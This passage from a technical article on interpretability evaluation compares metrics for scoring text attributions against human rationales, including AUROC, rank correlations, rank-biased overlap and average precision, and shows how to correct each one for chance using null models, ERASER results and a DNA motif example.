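The added text raises AUROC and lowers both correlations, although the explanation is the same. It creates 19,710 new pairs of tokens. In 720 of them, only one token is marked, and AUROC rises because the attribution orders all of these pairs correctly. In the other 18,990, neither token is marked. The person left these pairs tied but the attribution ordered them, so most of the attribution's ranking now has no counterpart in the human rationale. This lowers the correlations much more than the 720 correct pairs raise them.

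Even in a favourable case, such as a long text with half the tokens marked, a perfect attribution reaches a tau-b of only about 0.71 and a rho of about 0.87. The limit for tau-b is 0.16 at the average text length and base rate of Evidence Inference, and roughly 0.65 at those of e-SNLI. A tau-b of 0.15 would therefore be close to perfect on Evidence Inference but poor on e-SNLI.

For a single text, tau-b and rho are rescaled versions of AUROC, so they rank any two attributions without ties in the same order as AUROC does. Their averages over many texts can give a different order from AUROC's, because both correlations give more weight to texts whose base rate is closer to one half.

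Ties among the attributions can also inflate tau-b. Suppose a method gives its top four tokens in the short example a value of 1 and all the others 0. This discards most of its ranking, and AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.69, but tau-b rises from 0.34 to 0.38. In the long example, AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.74 while tau-b rises from 0.19 to 0.49. Tau-b can reach 1 only if the human rationale and the attributions tie the same pairs, so it favours methods that give most words a score of exactly zero.

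### Which ties should count

*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends Goodman and Kruskal's gamma over tau-b because tau-b only reduces the problem of ties. Gamma is (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*), which ignores every tied pair. Against a human rationale, it equals 2 AUROC − 1 when no attributions tie, which is 0.59 for the short example and 0.97 for the long one. Correcting tau for the human ties in this way therefore gives a rescaled AUROC, which also rises with easy text.

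*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) reaches the same result by dividing tau by the highest value the outcome allows. It explains that tau and rho fail here because they treat the prediction and the outcome alike, and only a measure that treats them differently can always give a perfect predictor the top score. The paper's C index extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two levels, such as the number of annotators who marked each token. For these counts, C is the share of correctly ordered pairs among token pairs with different counts, so researchers could skip the majority vote.

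Deutsch and colleagues take the opposite view of ties, but for a different task. They study automatic metrics that score machine translations. Human raters often give two translations the same score because neither contains an error. The raters have then judged the two equally good, so Deutsch and colleagues reward metrics that reproduce the tie. Annotators are not asked to compare the words they leave unmarked, so it makes little sense to penalise an attribution for ranking one of these words above another. This is the main argument for AUROC over tau-b and rho.

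All of these correlations are undefined if either side is constant, as when a person marks every word or a method gives every word the same score. Researchers usually leave such cases out of the average, but Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can distort results. When they rounded one translation metric's scores to a few levels, its average tau-b rose sharply because the hardest comparisons became undefined and were left out.

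### Long tails and the case for Pearson's r

Correlation is a more natural choice for comparing two attributions, since both consist of numbers. Jukić and colleagues argue that rank correlation is a poor choice even here, because it counts the noisy order of words with scores near zero. In their *Rashomon* example, a second attribution also gives "great" the only large score (0.80), but reverses the small scores of the other six words.

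Of the 21 pairs of words, the six that include "great" are concordant and the other 15 are discordant, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's *r* is 0.99. Someone looking at the two highlighted sentences would see the same explanation twice, which matches the high *r* rather than the negative tau.

Jukić and colleagues then compared four attribution methods on an older recurrent network and DistilBERT, using four datasets: SUBJ (subjective and objective film snippets), SST (sentences from film reviews), TREC (questions sorted by type) and IMDB (full film reviews). Averaged over all pairs of methods, tau ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 for the recurrent network and from 0.15 to 0.18 for DistilBERT. The corresponding ranges for *r* were higher, at 0.52 to 0.72 and 0.28 to 0.36. They took this as a sign that tau had harshly penalised small differences between words of similar importance.

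Higher values alone don't support this, because tau and *r* are on different scales. For normally distributed data, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(*r*), so an *r* of 0.50 corresponds to a tau of 0.33. The table applies this conversion to the results for two of the methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

| Model | Dataset | tau | *r* | tau expected from *r* |
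|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent network | SST | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Recurrent network | TREC | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Recurrent network | IMDB | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| DistilBERT | SUBJ | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| DistilBERT | SST | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

On SUBJ and SST, the difference in scale accounts for nearly the whole gap. More of the gap remains on TREC and IMDB, which may be due to noise among unimportant words. The conversion is rough because attributions are not normally distributed, but the table gives much weaker support for *r* than the *Rashomon* example does.

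One large value can almost completely determine Pearson's *r*. Without the word "great", the *r* between the two *Rashomon* attributions is −1. Deutsch and colleagues describe a similar case where adding one extreme point to a noisy set of scores produced an *r* of 0.99, compared with a tau of 0.82.

This matters even more when the comparison is with human marks. If an attribution ranks the four marked tokens of the short example at the top, AUROC and AP are both 1. If those four tokens have equal values and the others have 0, *r* is also 1. If the first has a value of 1 and all the others are close to 0, *r* is only 0.46, although the ranking is still perfect. If the one large value belongs to an unmarked token and the four marked tokens rank next, *r* is −0.11 while AUROC is 0.94. Against a human rationale, *r* therefore depends as much on how evenly a method spreads its scores as on which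 words it scores highest.

Pearson's *r* is also unstable when the scores barely vary, as Wang and Kong (2022) point out in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*. Suppose three words have attributions of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30 in one run and 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 in the next. The runs are practically identical, but *r* is −0.5. Tau-b is also −0.5, so switching to ranks doesn't help. Wang and Kong, who train image classifiers to have stable attributions, prefer cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists of scores. Here it is above 0.999. Its drawback is that it is close to 1 for any two nearly flat sets of positive scores, whatever small differences they contain.

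Finally, multiplying all scores by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change *r*. Ignoring scale is useful because attribution methods use different units, but ignoring shifts can hide a real disagreement. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 correlate perfectly with −0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, yet the first two words support the label in one explanation and count against it in the other. Such shifts don't change tau, rho, AUROC or AP either.

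### The call to stop using rank correlation

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions relied heavily on Kendall's tau. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlate only weakly with simple gradient-based and word-removal scores, and took this as evidence against attention as an explanation. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with five newer attribution methods, five datasets and two models, and concluded that researchers should stop evaluating attention this way.

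Their strongest evidence comes from DistilBERT, where the average tau between attention and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. The other methods also hardly agreed with one another. Their average tau ranged from 0.00 to 0.29, excluding pairs where one method builds on the other. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, reached only 0.04 to 0.18. If the established methods don't agree with one another, it is unreasonable to require attention to agree with them.

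The argument is weaker for the recurrent network, the kind of model that Jain and Wallace had studied. On the two single-text datasets, the established methods agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.97, but with attention at only 0.11 to 0.25. Neely and colleagues note that some methods agreed strongly on these tasks, but regard this as an exception.

They also give a real counterpart to the *Rashomon* example. For one sentence about a film, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau between the methods was 0.01. Pearson's *r* may not solve this problem in general, because Neely and colleagues report in a footnote that Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients gave similar results. This is consistent with the figures from Jukić and colleagues, whose *r* for DistilBERT was about twice as high as tau but still weak, at 0.28 to 0.36.

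All of this evidence compares attribution methods with each other, not with human rationales. Researchers had used agreement between methods as a test of faithfulness. Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether explanations match their intuition, which would test plausibility instead.

### Rank-biased overlap

Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, asked people to rank words as well as highlight them. They argue that ordinary correlation tests are unsuitable for such data, because people rank only the few words they consider important, while an attribution method ranks all of them. A suitable measure must accept lists that differ in length and content, and give the most weight to the top ranks. They chose rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber and colleagues introduced in 2010.

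RBO compares the two lists at every depth. Let *A*(*d*) be the number of items that appear in the first *d* places of both lists, divided by *d*. Then

RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d*−1) × *A*(*d*), summed over *d* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Jørgensen and colleagues explain the parameter *p* (here not the base rate) through a reader who goes down both lists from the top and stops after each place with probability 1 − *p*. RBO is the overlap the reader can expect to have seen on stopping. It is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. For short lists, they used an extrapolated version. If both lists end at the same depth, this version assumes that the overlap at that depth continues further down.

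Their annotators ranked three words per sentence on average, so they set *p* to 0.68, which puts about 86% of the weight on the first three places. By the same formula, the first place alone has 54%.

Suppose that the person in the short example also ranked the four marked tokens, in the same order as the attribution. The attribution puts the person's first choice 1st, their second choice 3rd and the other two below 4th. The overlap at depths one to four is then 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and the extrapolated RBO is 0.68 (equal to *p* only by coincidence). If the person had swapped their first and second choices, RBO would be 0.36. If they had ranked the four tokens in reverse, it would be 0.21. AUROC and AP are the same in all three cases because they don't use the human order. The long example gives the same RBO values.

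RBO thus replaces the choice of k with a choice of *p*, which also affects the results. With *p* = 0.9, the scores for the matching and reversed orders are much closer, at 0.56 and 0.39. A low *p* also makes the score sensitive to noise at the top of the ranking. Jukić and colleagues note that rankings are unstable when the most important words have similar scores, and swapping two such words can change RBO considerably.

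Jørgensen and colleagues used 250 sentences from English film reviews, with corrected translations into Danish and Italian. Native speakers highlighted the passages that supported the sentiment and ranked up to five words by importance. The researchers trained two multilingual language models, varying the combination of training and test language, and computed attributions with LIME and SHAP. They measured AUROC against the highlighted passages and RBO against the ranked words, using the top five words of each attribution.

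| | SHAP | LIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (highlighted passages) | 0.685 | 0.660 | 0.673 |
| RBO (ranked words) | 0.495 | 0.511 | 0.503 |

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the average RBO as fair agreement, but judging this requires knowing what an uninformative ranking would score. The two scores, 0.67 and 0.50, are on different scales, so the gap between them does not mean that the methods are better at finding the passages than at ranking the words.

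SHAP has the higher AUROC and LIME the higher RBO, but SHAP's lead is much more consistent. SHAP had the higher AUROC in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, training language and test language, whereas LIME had the higher RBO in only 14. Half of LIME's average lead in RBO comes from three combinations, all with one of the two models trained on all three languages. The reversal has two possible causes, because AUROC was computed against highlighted passages and RBO against ranked words. LIME may be better at finding the most important words, or the ranked words may differ from the highlighted passages in a way that favours LIME. Computing AP on the highlighted passages would help separate these explanations, because AP also emphasises the top of the ranking but doesn't need a human ranking.

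Most datasets don't include a human ranking of words by importance, and one may be hard to collect. Neely and colleagues doubt that annotators could rank words reliably beyond a few strongly positive or negative ones. For example, when two words together create a contradiction between sentences, it is unclear which is more important. Words are probably easier to rank in film reviews than in most texts, because a single word such as "funny" often expresses the opinion.

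## Working out what an uninformative explanation would score

An average RBO of 0.50 between attributions and ranked words is hard to judge without knowing what an uninformative ranking would score. This value is the chance level. It is 0 for some scores and 0.5 for others, but for most it depends on the length of the text and the number of marked words. Once it is known, one formula puts any score on a common scale:

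corrected score = (score − chance level) / (maximum − chance level).

Subtracting the chance level from a score, then dividing by the maximum score minus the chance level, gives 0 for an explanation at chance and 1 for a perfect one. A score of 0.50 with a chance level of 0.20 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.30/0.80 = 0.38. The adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie proposed in 1985 for comparing two groupings of the same items, has this form. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same correction to compare tests of whether language models agree with their own answers, because multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests have different chance levels.

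The correction also removes arbitrary differences of scale between metrics. Agreement@k never falls below 0.5 for two parties, but after correction it equals the corrected Jaccard index.

Some researchers instead divide the score by its chance level. The highest possible ratio then depends on the text. A perfect F1 is 5 times chance if chance is 0.20, but 50 times chance if it is 0.02.

### Chance levels for selected tokens

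Suppose an explanation selects *k* tokens at random from a text of *n* tokens, of which a person marked *h*. Each selected token has a probability of *h*/*n* of being a marked one, so the selection contains *kh*/*n* hits on average. Token F1 is twice the number of hits divided by *k* + *h*, so its chance level is

2*kh* / (*n*(*k* + *h*)).

If *k* equals *h*, the expected F1 of a random selection is the base rate, which is 0.20 in the short example and 0.02 in the long one. The example attribution has an F1 of 0.50 on both texts. Correcting for chance lowers this to 0.38 on the short text and 0.49 on the long one. A random selection of four tokens contains at least two of the marked ones 16% of the time in the short text, but only 0.2% of the time in the long one.

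The chance level of F1 rises with *k* and is highest for an explanation that selects the whole text. Precision is then the base rate *p* and recall is 1, so F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or 0.33 for the short example and 0.04 for the long one. Selecting everything scores surprisingly well when people mark a lot of the text. DeYoung and colleagues report a base rate of 19.1% for the 50 fully annotated film reviews in their validation data, which gives an F1 of about 0.32. If the test reviews have a similar base rate, this equals the best token F1 of the four models compared on them earlier (0.322). On CoS-E, a model trained with human rationales reached 0.331, whereas selecting every token would score about 0.4.

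The appropriate chance level depends on how *k* was chosen. If the researcher fixed it, a random selection of the same size is a sufficient baseline. If the method determined how much to highlight, its score should also beat the score from selecting every token. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) avoids F1 partly because F1 depends on the share of tokens selected. It uses Cohen's kappa, one of several coefficients that correct for chance.

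Plain accuracy has a much higher chance level. An explanation that selects four tokens at random agrees with the person, on average, on 68% of the tokens in the short example and 96% in the long one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* sets chance at one half for yes-or-no judgements, which is right only if at least one side says yes half the time. Using one half for highlights in the short example would give an accuracy of 0.80 a chance-corrected score of 0.60 instead of 0.38.

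The Jaccard index isn't proportional to the number of hits, so inserting the average number of hits into its formula doesn't give its average score. For the short example, inserting the average of 0.8 hits gives 0.11, but the average over all 4,845 possible selections of four tokens is 0.12. IOU F1 has no comparably simple formula, so its chance level has to be estimated by simulation.

### Chance levels for rankings

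A random ranking puts a marked token above an unmarked one half the time, so AUROC has a chance level of 0.5, and its corrected value is 2 AUROC − 1. Tau-b and rho have a chance level of 0, but their maximums are below 1 because the human marks are binary. Dividing each by its maximum also gives 2 AUROC − 1, so all three measures have the same corrected value.

For AP, researchers often use the base rate as the chance level. *Match Cutting* (2022), a study of film editing, supports this with a simulation of 10,000 items, in which the average AP of random rankings matched the base rate to two decimal places. The match does not hold for short lists. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, lists all ten possible rankings of five items, two of them relevant. Their AP ranges from 0.33 to 1.00 and averages 0.593, well above the base rate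 of 0.40.

AP exceeds the base rate because it measures precision only at marked tokens, where the ranking has just scored a hit. The exact value takes four steps:

1. The token in place *i* is a marked one with probability *h*/*n*.
2. If it is, the *i* − 1 places above it contain (*i* − 1)(*h* − 1)/(*n* − 1) marked tokens on average.
3. The expected precision at that token is therefore (1 + (*i* − 1)(*h* − 1)/(*n* − 1)) / *i*.
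4. Multiplying this by *h*/*n*, adding up over all places and dividing by *h* gives

expected AP = (1/*n*) × [*H* + (*h* − 1)(*n* − *H*)/(*n* − 1)],

where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a more general version for rankings cut off at any depth, and also derive the variance. Rearranging the formula shows how far AP exceeds the base rate *p*:

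expected AP = *p* + (1 − *p*)(*H* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

In the short example, *H* is 3.60 and the chance level is 0.31, against a base rate of 0.20. In the long example, the chance level is 0.04, more than twice the base rate of 0.02. The gap between the chance level and the base rate falls below 0.01 at about 600 tokens, which agrees with Bestgen's calculations. Using the base rate as the chance level is therefore harmless for full film reviews but wrong for single sentences. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* shows that the expected area under a precision-recall curve also depends on how one interpolates between its points, so the chance level and the score should come from the same formula.

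RBO has a simple chance level when both lists contain *s* items drawn at random from *n* tokens. The expected overlap at depth *d* is then *d*/*n*. Inserting this into the extrapolated formula gives

expected RBO = (1 − *p*^*s*) / (*n*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is again RBO's own parameter. In the study with the average of 0.50, *p* was 0.68 and each attribution supplied five words. Its sentences averaged 15 to 17 tokens, according to Brandl and Eberle. Two random five-item lists from 17 tokens score 0.16 on average, so an RBO of 0.50 is well above chance. Its corrected value is about 0.41, while the study's average AUROC of 0.67 becomes 0.35. The ranked words therefore no longer look like the weaker result. The comparison is rough because annotators ranked about three words on average, and for two three-item lists the chance level would be 0.13.

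Hwang and colleagues use RBO to compare rankings of all features, with *p* set to 1 − 1/*n*. With eight features, two random rankings would score 0.66 on average under these settings, so an RBO of 0.50 would be below chance rather than a natural midpoint.

The table shows each score for the example attribution before and after correction. For RBO, we assume that the person ranked the four marked tokens in the same order as the attribution.

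| Score | Short: raw | Short: chance | Short: corrected | Long: raw | Long: chance | Long: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, k = 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Token F1, k = 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Jaccard, k = 4 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| tau-b | 0.34 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.97 |
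| rho | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.97 |
| AP | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| RBO, p = 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

Correction makes accuracy and F1 identical here, and it makes AUROC, tau-b and rho identical to one another. Zero and one now mean the same thing for every score, but values in between depend on how each score weights errors, so the same explanation of the short text still gets anything from 0.24 to 0.64.

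### ERASER's scores against random ones

DeYoung and colleagues also assigned random scores to the tokens in every ERASER dataset and averaged the results over ten runs. They included these results as a reference for their faithfulness measures, but the same table rows report AUPRC, so they also give its chance levels. The models are long outdated, so the results are useful here only as a worked example.

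| Dataset | Random AUPRC | Attention AUPRC | Attention, corrected | Gradient, corrected | LIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
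| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

Attention has its highest raw score on CoS-E, but chance accounts for almost all of that score. After correction for chance, CoS-E drops from first place to sixth, and Evidence Inference rises from third to first.

Correcting for chance cannot change the order of methods within a dataset, because they share the same chance level. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention agreed better with human rationales than the other two methods did, and it still leads on five of the seven datasets. But on two of those five, CoS-E and MultiRC, its corrected scores are only 0.03 and 0.07, which readers could not tell from the raw scores of 0.606 and 0.244.

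Six of the 21 attribution scores are below the random ones: attention and gradients on FEVER, and gradients and LIME on both CoS-E and BoolQ. Most of these gaps are too small to mean anything, but LIME scored 0.544 on CoS-E against 0.594 for random scores, which suggests it tended to rank the marked words low.

The corrected scores still don't show that attention works better on some tasks than on others. Evidence Inference and BoolQ have by far the longest texts, and DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on them, so they used a recurrent network with older word representations. The two highest attention scores therefore come from a different model as well as longer texts. Length alone can't explain these scores, since gradients and LIME scored at chance with the same model and texts.

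The random score for CoS-E is also odd. With that dataset's average length and base rate, the formula for AP gives about 0.35, far below the reported 0.594. For MultiRC, it gives 0.19, almost exactly the reported value. The CoS-E evaluation may have covered only part of each input, such as the question without the answer options, which would raise the base rate. Running random scores through the same evaluation code accounts for such details, which a formula based on dataset averages misses. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) likewise measured the chance level for heart-ultrasound images by scoring random maps, because the share of the image that experts had marked gave a different value.

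### Deciding what counts as uninformative

The chance levels so far assume that an uninformative explanation is equally likely to pick any token. This assumption is a null model, meaning a rule for generating uninformative explanations. An explanation can usually beat it just by avoiding commas and articles. A stricter null model keeps some property of the real attribution, such as how often it picks nouns, and randomises the rest. The corrected score then counts only the agreement beyond what that property produces.

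The choice of null model can matter more than the choice of score. The table shows four null models for the short example, with an F1 of 0.50 throughout.

| Property kept | How to randomise the rest | Assumption about the text | Chance F1 | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shuffle the attributions over all tokens | None | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Phrases | Slide the whole attribution along the text, wrapping around at the end | None | 0.20 | 0.38 |
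| Word class | Shuffle only among words of the same class | All marked and selected tokens are among ten words of one class | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Position | Shuffle only within the same sentence | All marked and selected tokens are in one sentence of eight tokens | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The null model also explains why the corrected F1 is higher for the long example. Shuffling over all 200 tokens gives the explanation credit for avoiding the 180 added tokens. If those tokens are plot summary that nobody would mark, shuffling only among the original 20 is more sensible. The chance level then stays at 0.20 and the corrected F1 at 0.38.

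Sliding the attribution keeps neighbouring scores together. The average F1 is the same as for a full shuffle, but individual results vary more because hits come in groups. If the four marked tokens form one phrase and the explanation also selects a four-token phrase, a random slide produces at least two hits 25% of the time, compared with 16% for a full shuffle. This difference affects judgements about whether a score could be due to luck.

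For IOU F1, the chance level depends on whether the random tokens form a phrase or are scattered. A randomly placed four-token phrase matches the human one 15% of the time, whereas four scattered tokens do so less than 1% of the time. A baseline of scattered tokens would therefore make almost any method that selects phrases look good.

Some annotation rules restrict where marks can appear. In e-SNLI, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. If that sentence has eight of the 20 tokens, an explanation that picks four of those eight at random reaches an F1 of 0.50 on average, the same as the example attribution. In film reviews, marks may cluster near the end if reviewers save their verdict for last.

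A null model should also select as many tokens as the real explanation does. Kamp and colleagues (2024) found that attribution methods agreed more on phrases (0.69) than on tokens (0.61) under dynamic k, but they compared these values with random baselines for a fixed k of 4, which were 0.57 for phrases and 0.54 for tokens. Correcting for these baselines gives an agreement of 0.28 for phrases and 0.15 for tokens, which makes phrases look clearly better.

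But dynamic k selects more than four tokens on average for all six methods. Under dynamic k, each method's agreement with its own shuffled attributions averaged 0.66 for phrases and 0.58 for tokens. Corrected for these chance levels, agreement is only 0.09 for phrases and 0.08 for tokens. Most of the apparent advantage of phrases therefore arises because random selections also agree more often on phrases.

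A null model doesn't have to be completely random. For ranked features, Hwang and colleagues perturb one ranking by varying amounts and measure how much the results disagree. This gives them a scale for the disagreement between repeated runs of SHAP, which can reasonably be expected to share some order. A comparison between attributions and human marks has to establish whether they share anything at all, so its zero point should be an explanation that shares nothing relevant with the marks.

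A null model can be too strict. People mark adjectives in film reviews because adjectives often express the opinion, and a model may rely on them for the same reason. A null model that keeps word class removes this legitimate agreement along with the accidental kind. If it kept the identity of every word, it would reproduce the real score, leaving no difference to measure. It therefore makes sense to report the uniform chance level as the common zero and add the stricter null model that addresses the most likely objection. This model might keep position for a sentence-pair task and word class for sentiment.

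### Which words attribution methods prefer

Word class is especially important because attribution methods favor different classes. Kamp and colleagues examined the top four tokens from each of their six methods on e-SNLI. For Integrated Gradients, Gradient-times-Input and their combination, about 10% of these tokens were punctuation. For Integrated Gradients, about 40% were stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). LIME, Partition SHAP and Vanilla Gradient favored word classes more similar to those people favor.

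Kamp and colleagues then compared the first three methods with the other three and with people, separately for stop words, punctuation and parts of speech. Of these 36 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, while comparisons within either group showed none. Methods that selected similar word classes to people also tended to agree more with people.

This does not prove that word class caused the higher agreement, since a method that finds the right words will also find the right classes. Shuffling attributions within each class would separate the two explanations. If LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients disappeared after correcting for this null model, the lead would come from LIME's preference for nouns and verbs rather than from picking the right ones.

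Nearly every e-SNLI pair contains two full stops, so full stops are unlikely to reveal the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods detect roughly where the important words are and assign part of the score to a neighbouring token, which may also explain why they highlight punctuation. A token-level score would treat this near miss as a plain error.

The kinds of tokens that attribution methods select also change with the model and task. Brandl and Eberle applied Gradient-times-Input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, to four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Among the tokens that most affected the answer in news articles about forced labour, stop words made up 12% to 25% of those chosen by attribution methods and 34% to 39% of those from human rationales. The attribution methods favoured names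 of organisations and people, dates and source labels such as "Reuters". On e-SNLI, by contrast, Integrated Gradients had selected more stop words than people did.

The highest attributions often went to tokens outside the article that no annotator could have marked, such as the token that opens every input to a model. If such a token ranked first in the short example and pushed everything else down by one, AP would fall from 0.61 to 0.42, and the corrected AP from 0.43 to 0.18. Researchers should therefore remove these tokens before computing either the score or its chance level, so that the result doesn't depend on the input format.

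### Simple baselines

Beyond random explanations, a few simple rules show how far one can get without looking inside the model:

- The content-word rule selects only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with ties broken at random.
- The rare-word rule scores each word by how seldom it occurs in a large collection of texts.
- The sentiment-word rule selects words from a published list of positive and negative words.

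The first two contain no information about the task, but the sentiment list contains a lot, so it is better used as a competing method than as the zero point of a corrected score.

Research on reading shows how well such a rule can do. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used eye-tracking data from 12 native English speakers, who read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to find relations such as who worked where. The researchers averaged how long people looked at each word and correlated these times with the attention of BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and T5. As a baseline, they used each word's rarity in the British National Corpus, a measure that ignores the rest of the sentence.

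For the film reviews, this baseline correlated more strongly with reading times than any of the models' attention scores did. Only the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements from psychology, did about as well. On Wikipedia sentences, BERT did better than word rarity. The table shows the correlations for 48 Wikipedia sentences that participants read both normally and while looking for relations. "Attention flow" traces attention through all layers of a model.

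| Predictor of reading time | Normal reading | Looking for relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The correlation between T5's attention and human reading is 0.48, which is well above the chance level of 0 but below the 0.58 that word rarity achieves. T5's correlation might exist entirely because both people and T5 attend more to rare words.

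People look longer at a rare name because it is harder to read, whether or not it matters for the label, so word rarity probably predicts gaze better than it predicts which words people highlight as a rationale. Brandl and colleagues also fed words to a fine-tuned BERT one at a time, and the probability of the correct answer rose more slowly when the rarest words came first than when the order was random. A rule can therefore match human behaviour well and still pick words that are of little use to the classifier.

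An attribution that does not beat a simple baseline may still be correct. If a sentiment classifier relies on the same words as a list of sentiment words, a faithful attribution will score about the same as the list. But that score gives no reason to believe the attribution reveals anything about this particular model, because someone without access to the model could have got the same score. An attribution that beats the baselines contains more information about the human rationale than they do, but that information may not come from the model's reasoning.

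### Chance correction on DNA sequences

A genomics study shows that chance correction can change published conclusions. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA, usually at a short characteristic sequence called a motif. Researchers train a model to recognise stretches of DNA that a particular factor binds, then check whether the model's attributions point to the known motif. The motif takes the place of the human rationale, but it comes from binding data rather than a person's judgement.

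Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied this kind of score for 268 factors. The score is the share of the motif covered by the motif-length stretch with the highest total attribution. For a motif of *L* bases in a window of *N*, a randomly placed stretch covers *L*/(*N* − *L* + 1) of the motif on average. With windows of 512 bases and motifs of 6 to 21, the chance level ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427, a 3.6-fold difference. A recovery rate of 0.04 would be about chance for the longest motif and more than three times chance for the shortest.

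The chance level also depends on where the motifs are. Researchers usually centre the windows on binding sites, so motifs cluster near the middle. When Han and Kim drew random positions from the actual distribution of motif positions, the chance levels of five factors rose by a further factor of 1.59 to 2.02.

An earlier study had sorted these five factors into three groups. It reported good recovery for CTCF and MAX, degraded recovery for GATA1, and almost none for SP1 and TBP. Han and Kim applied the correction with the position-based chance levels:

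| Factor | Recovery in the earlier study | Raw recovery | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | good | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | degraded | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | good | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| SP1 | almost none | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |
| TBP | almost none | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |

Han and Kim conclude that only two groups remain: three factors with recovery above chance and two without. GATA1, the supposed intermediate case, does better than MAX, one of the two successes. They also warn against reading the small negative values as a sign that attributions avoid the motif.

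The correction explains only part of this change, because GATA1 is already ahead of MAX in the raw column. The values appear to come from Han and Kim's own models, although the paper elsewhere attributes them to a plot in the earlier study. Han and Kim also read recovery rates from that plot and divided them by the uniform chance levels, which gave 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1. Multiplying these ratios by the chance levels gives raw rates of about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.29, so GATA1 was close to MAX in the earlier study too, and both were far below CTCF.

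Repeated training makes the order of GATA1 and MAX even less certain. Over five runs, the corrected score for GATA1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, which overlaps with the range of 0.28 to 0.33 for MAX. It is more certain that SP1 and TBP score at chance. Their models scored random DNA even higher than real binding sites, so they probably did not depend on the motif, and there was little for an attribution to show.

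Han and Kim describe the uniform null model as a way to set the scale's zero point rather than to test significance. They argue that a simple null model is enough for this because clustering of motifs changes how much scores vary but not their average. The same argument holds for phrases and token F1, where sliding and shuffling give the same average. It does not extend to position, which raised the average by up to a factor of two in their own results.

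For text, the chance level depends on the particular text, annotation and score. The 3.6-fold range came from motif length alone, in windows of equal size. Documents vary much more, and ERASER's random AUPRC differs 42-fold between Evidence Inference and CoS-E. The motif formula applies to text only when one phrase is highlighted and the explanation selects a phrase of the same length. Most rationales consist of several phrases of different lengths, so it is safer to simulate the chance level by shuffling the attributions or sliding them along each text, then scoring them with the same code as the originals.

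## Choosing a coefficient that corrects for chance

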